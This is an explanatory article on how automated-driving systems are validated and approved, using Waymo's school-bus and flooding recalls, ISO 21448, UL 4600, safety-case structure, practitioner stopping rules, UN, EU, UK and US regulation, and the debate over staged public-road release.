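| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a corrected version on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall worked |

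In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to an interaction between two parts of its software. An older part kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The other, which the August release changed, predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The corrected version prioritizes waiting for the bus over getting out of the way.

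Waymo's data included this situation. The company told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. According to the recall report, the fault appeared only with the new release. "Present but not learned" therefore describes these first cases poorly, because the cars had apparently learned the correct behavior before an update overrode it.

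Such a fault is easy to miss in testing. If "thousands" means 2,000 encounters a week, the two dozen violations reported in Austin, Texas, over about four months are about one in every 1,400 encounters. At that rate, a regression test with 100 randomly chosen bus encounters would have had about a 7% chance of including a violation. Violations elsewhere, and any that nobody reported, would make the true rate higher.

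Other incidents had different causes. In the one that prompted the federal investigation, the car approached from an angle at which its sensors could not detect the flashing lights and stop sign, according to the company's statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district discussed collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" in December. This suggests, but does not prove, that some kinds of bus signal were scarce in the training data.

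In the January case, the car responded correctly and the remote agent made the mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reports that the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent the agent, who was in Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

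The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency's query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says that it has improved the cars' behaviour considerably and has received no citations since March 2026. That may be true, but the company evidently declared the defect repaired before it had found all the ways its cars could pass a school bus.

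### Fallbacks without a smaller domain

When a model makes a mistake, an independent check may stop the vehicle from acting on it. Waymo describes a separate onboard system that compares every path its driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic law, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The value of such a check depends on how often it fails at the same time as the driving software. Suppose the software proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 decisions and the check catches 99% of these. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million decisions. If 10% of the dangerous paths come from something neither system recognises, such as a stop arm hidden from every sensor, and the check catches 99% of the rest, one gets through about every 920,000 decisions.

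The usual fallback after that is a safe stop, which works well for one car on a quiet street. In San Francisco, waiting was the cautious choice for each car, but together the waiting cars obstructed the city during an emergency. Stanford CIS, a technology and law centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might require moving certain cars in a certain order. Remote help that treats each car separately may not be able to do that.

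Remote help also needs a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A disaster can therefore cut off the cars just when most of them need advice. The advice may also be wrong, as in the January school-bus case. At Level 5, remote help could require a very large number of agents. If automated vehicles covered all 3.2 trillion miles driven in the US each year and needed one minute of help every 1,000 miles, about 18,000 agents would have to work an eight-hour shift every day, with more needed at peak times.

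Level 5 removes the option to withdraw cars from conditions they can't handle. Waymo used that option in April 2026, after an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo barred its cars from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This let it protect all 3,791 affected vehicles while it was still developing a permanent repair.

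A Level 5 vehicle may refuse to enter deep water, as a sensible driver would. But its developer can't keep it off fast roads whenever heavy rain is likely, because ordinary drivers still use those roads, so the vehicle has to judge the water itself. It can still take another route, stop where a typical driver would also give up, or slow down. Slowing down helps most when the danger is physical. At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 4 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down helps much less when the software has misunderstood what the situation requires, as with the car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed the school bus.

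## How teams and regulators decide that the evidence suffices

Whoever decides that a driving system is ready for service has to work with an incomplete list of driving conditions, a rough estimate of what the list is missing, and too few miles of driving to estimate the death rate with much confidence. The main standards and regulations require the developer to set a target, argue that the vehicle meets it, and keep checking after release, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. This leaves a lot to judgement, so a good safety argument has to show outsiders where judgements were made.

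### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every part of a vehicle works as designed, such as a camera failing to pick out a cyclist against a low sun. Engineers call this field "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Reichenbächer and colleagues list typical causes from the standard: the system misperceives its surroundings, copes badly with variations in sensor input, or makes a decision that people don't expect. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a braking computer that overheats and shuts down.

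ISO 21448 sorts every relevant scenario into one of four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A left turn at an empty junction in daylight | A left turn into low sun, which the team knows can blind the camera |
| Unknown | A horse-drawn carriage that nobody thought of, but that the vehicle would handle correctly | A car that waits for a school bus and then decides it is in the way, before anyone at Waymo had seen this happen |

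Engineers address known hazards by changing the vehicle, and must evaluate the risk that remains from each one. For unknown hazards, they need statistical evidence that the total risk is low. Counting scenarios isn't enough, because one common and severe hazard can add more risk than a thousand minor ones.

A "triggering condition" is whatever sets off the dangerous behaviour, such as spray that hides oncoming traffic from the camera. In this example, someone can get hurt only if an oncoming vehicle is also close enough to hit. ISO 21448 requires teams to consider whether the two tend to occur together. Suppose spray hides the view in 0.2% of left turns, and an oncoming vehicle is dangerously close in 20%. A team that counted these separately and treated them as independent would expect them to coincide in 0.04% of turns. But oncoming vehicles throw up the spray, so one might be close in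 90% of the turns where spray hides the view. The two would then coincide in 0.18% of turns, 4.5 times as often as the team expected.

The standard also separates the risk that a developer will accept from the test that shows the system stays within it, and the developer has to justify both numbers. An acceptance criterion might be at most one injury crash per million unprotected left turns. The matching validation target could be three million such turns without an injury crash, which would demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

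ISO 21448 requires that the test strategy "shall consider the sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", and that the risk from unknown hazards meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". It gives no number for either. The team must define and justify an appropriate amount of work for each method it uses. Omitting the numbers is reasonable because the standard covers everything from emergency braking to driverless taxis, and no single number would suit them all. But two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same dataset complies.

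Complying with ISO 21448 also doesn't prove that a vehicle is safe. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) calls it a common misconception that following this standard and ISO 26262 fully covers safety. The paper also rejects testing only situations that look critical, because a situation that is routine for one system can be critical for another with a different design.

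### One branch of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Teams often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the reasoning below it and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a common way to draw one. A complete case for a vehicle has a great many branches. Here is one for unprotected left turns, with invented numbers:

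| Part | Content | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The data cover unprotected left turns well enough for release | What "well enough" means |
| Argument | The list of conditions is sound, each combination has enough examples, few types remain unseen, and the vehicle performs well on turns kept out of training | Whether anything else matters |
| Coverage evidence | 90 of 96 combinations of light, weather and oncoming road user have at least 50 separate encounters | The choice of attributes, and of 50 |
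| Estimate of the unseen | 24 types occur exactly once in 40,000 encounters, so about 0.06% of turns will be of a new type | What counts as a new type, and whether future driving will resemble the log |
| Test results | No crashes in 30,000 supervised turns, and few in simulation | How to count turns in which the driver intervened, and how far to trust the simulator |
| Monitoring after release | Vehicles report new types of situation and near misses, and the developer suspends these turns above a set limit | The limit, and who can order the suspension |

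Six combinations have too few examples. A Level 5 developer can't exclude them, so it has to collect more data or argue that the vehicle can handle them anyway, for instance because it does well in similar conditions.

Thirty thousand left turns without a crash are weaker evidence than they seem. They show, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle crashes less than once in 10,000 turns, which is about 14 years of driving for someone who makes two such turns a day. At the American rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year has a police-reported crash of any kind about once every 30 years. The road tests therefore can't rule out a vehicle that crashes on left turns alone about twice as often as an average driver crashes in all driving. Simulation has to supply the rest of the evidence, so the safety case needs a separate branch to show that the simulator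 models left turns accurately.

### Surprises as a measure

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres the assessment on the safety case. UL published it in 2020, and Koopman was its main author. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, but sets no pass mark or required mileage.

The standard also asks developers to link measurements, which it calls safety performance indicators, to the claims in the safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it casts doubt on a claim even if nobody has been hurt. A surprise on the road is also useful evidence because it may reveal something the safety case omitted or got wrong.

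In the left-turn example, if 0.06% of turns are of a type not in the log, as estimated, a fleet that makes 10,000 turns in its first week should report about six of them. If it reports 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the estimate was wrong or the fleet is driving in different conditions from those in the log. The developer learns this within a week, whereas finding out that the crash rate is too high could take millions of turns.

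This measure works only if the vehicle detects unexpected events. If the trigger that flags them were broken, the fleet would report very few, and its safety case would appear to be holding up well. The developer can check for this by placing known oddities on a test route, such as a mannequin holding a stop sign, and counting how many the vehicles report.

### When companies stop testing

Companies keep most of this decision process confidential, but Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The interviewees included testers, engineers, a researcher and a managing director, with 2 to 12 years of experience in automated driving. Each interview was a 45- to 75-minute video call built around nine questions. The researchers let participants correct their transcripts and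 grouped the answers into themes without a preset list.

The participants described several ways to decide when to stop testing or move to the next stage:

| Stopping rule | What participants said | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and performance measures | Two use them to decide whether they need more tests | The result depends on the list of conditions |
| Prior requirements | One compares results with requirements set before testing began | The requirements may be wrong |
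| Data saturation | Two look for enough driving data, and for behaviour that stays as expected while the mileage grows | Rare events hardly affect the result |
| Staged mileage targets | One described releases in phases, each with a mileage target | Someone has to choose the target |
| Outside benchmarks | One treats certification tests as the minimum and human crash statistics as the higher standard | Certification scenarios are known in advance |
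| Engineering experience | Two rely on it partly, when the boundary is unclear | Outsiders can't check it |

Two participants added that time and resources also affect how much testing they do.

Setting requirements beforehand is the soundest of these rules, because the team can't relax them after seeing the results. Data saturation is a much weaker reason to release a vehicle. If a team completes a phase's target of 100,000 miles and nothing unexpected happens, it can be 95% confident that surprises occur at most about once every 33,000 miles. That might be enough to let more supervised cars onto the road, but it is very little evidence about serious crashes.

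Participants had practical ways to add scenarios, such as mining road data or generating new ones with AI, but none had an established method for telling when scenario coverage or realism was sufficient. One participant, from a large vehicle manufacturer in Sweden, builds safety arguments in goal structuring notation and still finds "safe enough" hard to define. Song and colleagues propose a six-stage process that links each test to the claim it supports, but no company has yet tried the full process in a project.

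Nine people are a small sample, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. None worked in the United States, where Waymo and Tesla are based. The researchers also didn't inspect any company's tests or records. The study therefore shows that companies use these rules, but not how common each one is.

Waymo has published more than most developers about how it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) describes a review of each new software version against criteria that include its predicted collision risk and its performance in collision-avoidance tests. This is more systematic than relying on engineering experience, and high mileage can't make up for a poor result elsewhere. But Waymo doesn't publish the thresholds for passing, so outsiders can't check whether a particular version should have passed.

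### What regulators ask for

No UN, EU, British or US federal rule on automated driving is known to set a minimum number of miles, hours or recorded scenarios. Regulators mostly ask manufacturers to explain how they chose their tests and why the results are good enough.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements, because countries belong to two different treaties. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an online record of the negotiations, reports that twelve parties voted for it on 24 June, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and three abstained. The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start incorporating it into national law or explain in writing why it can't.

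The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries would recognise each other's approvals. Countries have six months to object before the regulation counts as adopted, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The UN's treaty office received the text on 28 July, so that period can't end before late January 2027. In June, the Emirates' news agency WAM reported in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

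Both sets of rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles and report on their performance. WAM adds that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at the forum's March meeting that the drafts depend more on this kind of evidence than on strict tests with pass marks.

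The manufacturer has to describe how it selects scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the system will encounter, according to the text that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets Regulation 185 much more strictly, claiming that manufacturers must prove coverage with metrics and targets and that "miles driven is not evidence". Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict interpretation. Its remark about mileage also goes too far, since the rules call for real-world trials. Still, a manufacturer would find it hard to defend its choice of scenarios without some measure of coverage.

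How strict the rule is will depend on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. An older UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, already used the phrase for collisions that a vehicle must not cause. Op den Camp and colleagues want to give it a statistical basis by recording how often each category of scenario occurs and simulating how much harm the vehicle would cause in it:

total risk ≤ Σ (frequency of category *i* × average harm in category *i*)

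The sum is an upper limit because the same crash may count twice when categories overlap. The data included 6,316 cut-ins from more than 110,000 km of European motorway. Drivers in the Netherlands most often cut in about 0.65 seconds ahead of the other car, compared with 0.85 seconds in Germany, although the German sample had only 161 cut-ins. If that difference is real, a gap that is routine in one country could be unusual in the other. The formula also works only if the categories cover the whole domain, which a Level 5 developer can't confirm.

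EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires similar evidence. According to its introduction on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it sets parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and test results, especially those from simulation, and rules for what manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. Demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. The EU doesn't require that much driving, so manufacturers have to rely mainly on other evidence.

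Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve the evidence before a driverless service opens. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall. In the school-bus case it opened an investigation, and Waymo filed the recall itself. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' list *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (AAMVA, 2026) notes that NHTSA intends to publish new guidance on safe development and deployment. In October the agency listed possible chapters, including safety cases,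 validation and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The guidance would not be binding.

Some American states require permits. In 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed that companies complete at least 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars before moving to the next permit. A clean record over that distance would only rule out event rates above about one per 17,000 miles. This minimum can keep out companies with hardly any experience, but meeting it doesn't show that a vehicle is safe.

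The UN rules still leave a good deal to interpretation. The forum's guidance on them was still a draft in the spring, with a restructured version planned for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not definitive validation of the technology.

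### Is staged release an experiment on other road users?

All of these rules allow release before some of the evidence is available. Many developers therefore start with a few vehicles in a small area and expand if nothing goes wrong. Supporters consider this the only responsible way to get the missing evidence. Critics object that it makes everyone else on the road part of a test.

Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, set out an approval process for Singapore. A vehicle first has to pass a design review, simulation and physical tests. It may then drive on public roads, possibly only in certain places or conditions, while its developer uploads driving data almost in real time. The authorities can watch for problems, and new situations go into the scenario database for later tests. Ploeg and colleagues also point out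 that people may drive differently around automated vehicles. Recordings of ordinary traffic can't show that, so the evidence has to be collected with automated vehicles on the road.

Delaying release can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of the futures they modelled, early release saved more lives, partly because the vehicles improved faster. Musk made a related argument for Tesla's driver assistance in 2016, writing that it would be morally wrong to hold back a system that already made driving safer.

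Both arguments assume that the vehicle is already safer than a human driver. At the start of a staged release, nobody can know this from road data, since showing even a 20% reduction in deaths takes billions of miles. If the vehicle is 10% more dangerous than a human driver, early release causes extra deaths until someone notices.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object to judging safety by the total number of deaths alone. A fleet could reduce that number and still move risk onto people who were safer before, such as pedestrians. This is worse because pedestrians, unlike robotaxi passengers, haven't chosen to take that risk. Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving in a particular case.

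A simple calculation supports the critics' concern about early stages. After *n* miles without a death, the true rate could still be high enough, at 95% confidence, to cause about three deaths in the next *n* miles, whether *n* is one million or 275 million. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so after that distance the risk in the next stage is, at the same confidence, no higher than with human drivers. Human drivers would cause only about 0.01 deaths in one million miles, so a developer that expands from one million miles to two million needs other evidence that the additional risk is small.

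Both sides can cite Waymo's school-bus fault. Monitoring revealed the fault, and Waymo could correct every car remotely, which nobody can do with human drivers. But children getting off school buses were at risk during the eight weeks between the first known violation and the end of the update, and they remained at risk afterwards because cars kept passing the buses.

Staged release is therefore an experiment, but it can still be legitimate. The case for it is good if tests already suggest that the vehicle is at least as safe as ordinary drivers, the developer has published in advance what would make it halt the release, and someone outside the company can enforce that commitment. Otherwise the critics have the better argument, because a developer that sets its own mileage target, keeps the results private and decides alone whether to continue is asking other people to accept a risk they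 can't examine.

Level 5 poses a further difficulty because the developer eventually has to remove all limits on place and weather. A Level 4 developer can limit each stage to places and weather where it has evidence, and the EU takes a similar approach to approvals. According to a 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU is adding requirements suited to car parks and very low speeds before it allows unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles. A Level 5 developer can begin in the same way, and after removing the last limits on place and weather, it can still limit the number of vehicles. A hundred cars spread across a country would put far fewer people at risk than a hundred thousand, but they would take a thousand times as long to encounter the same rare situations.
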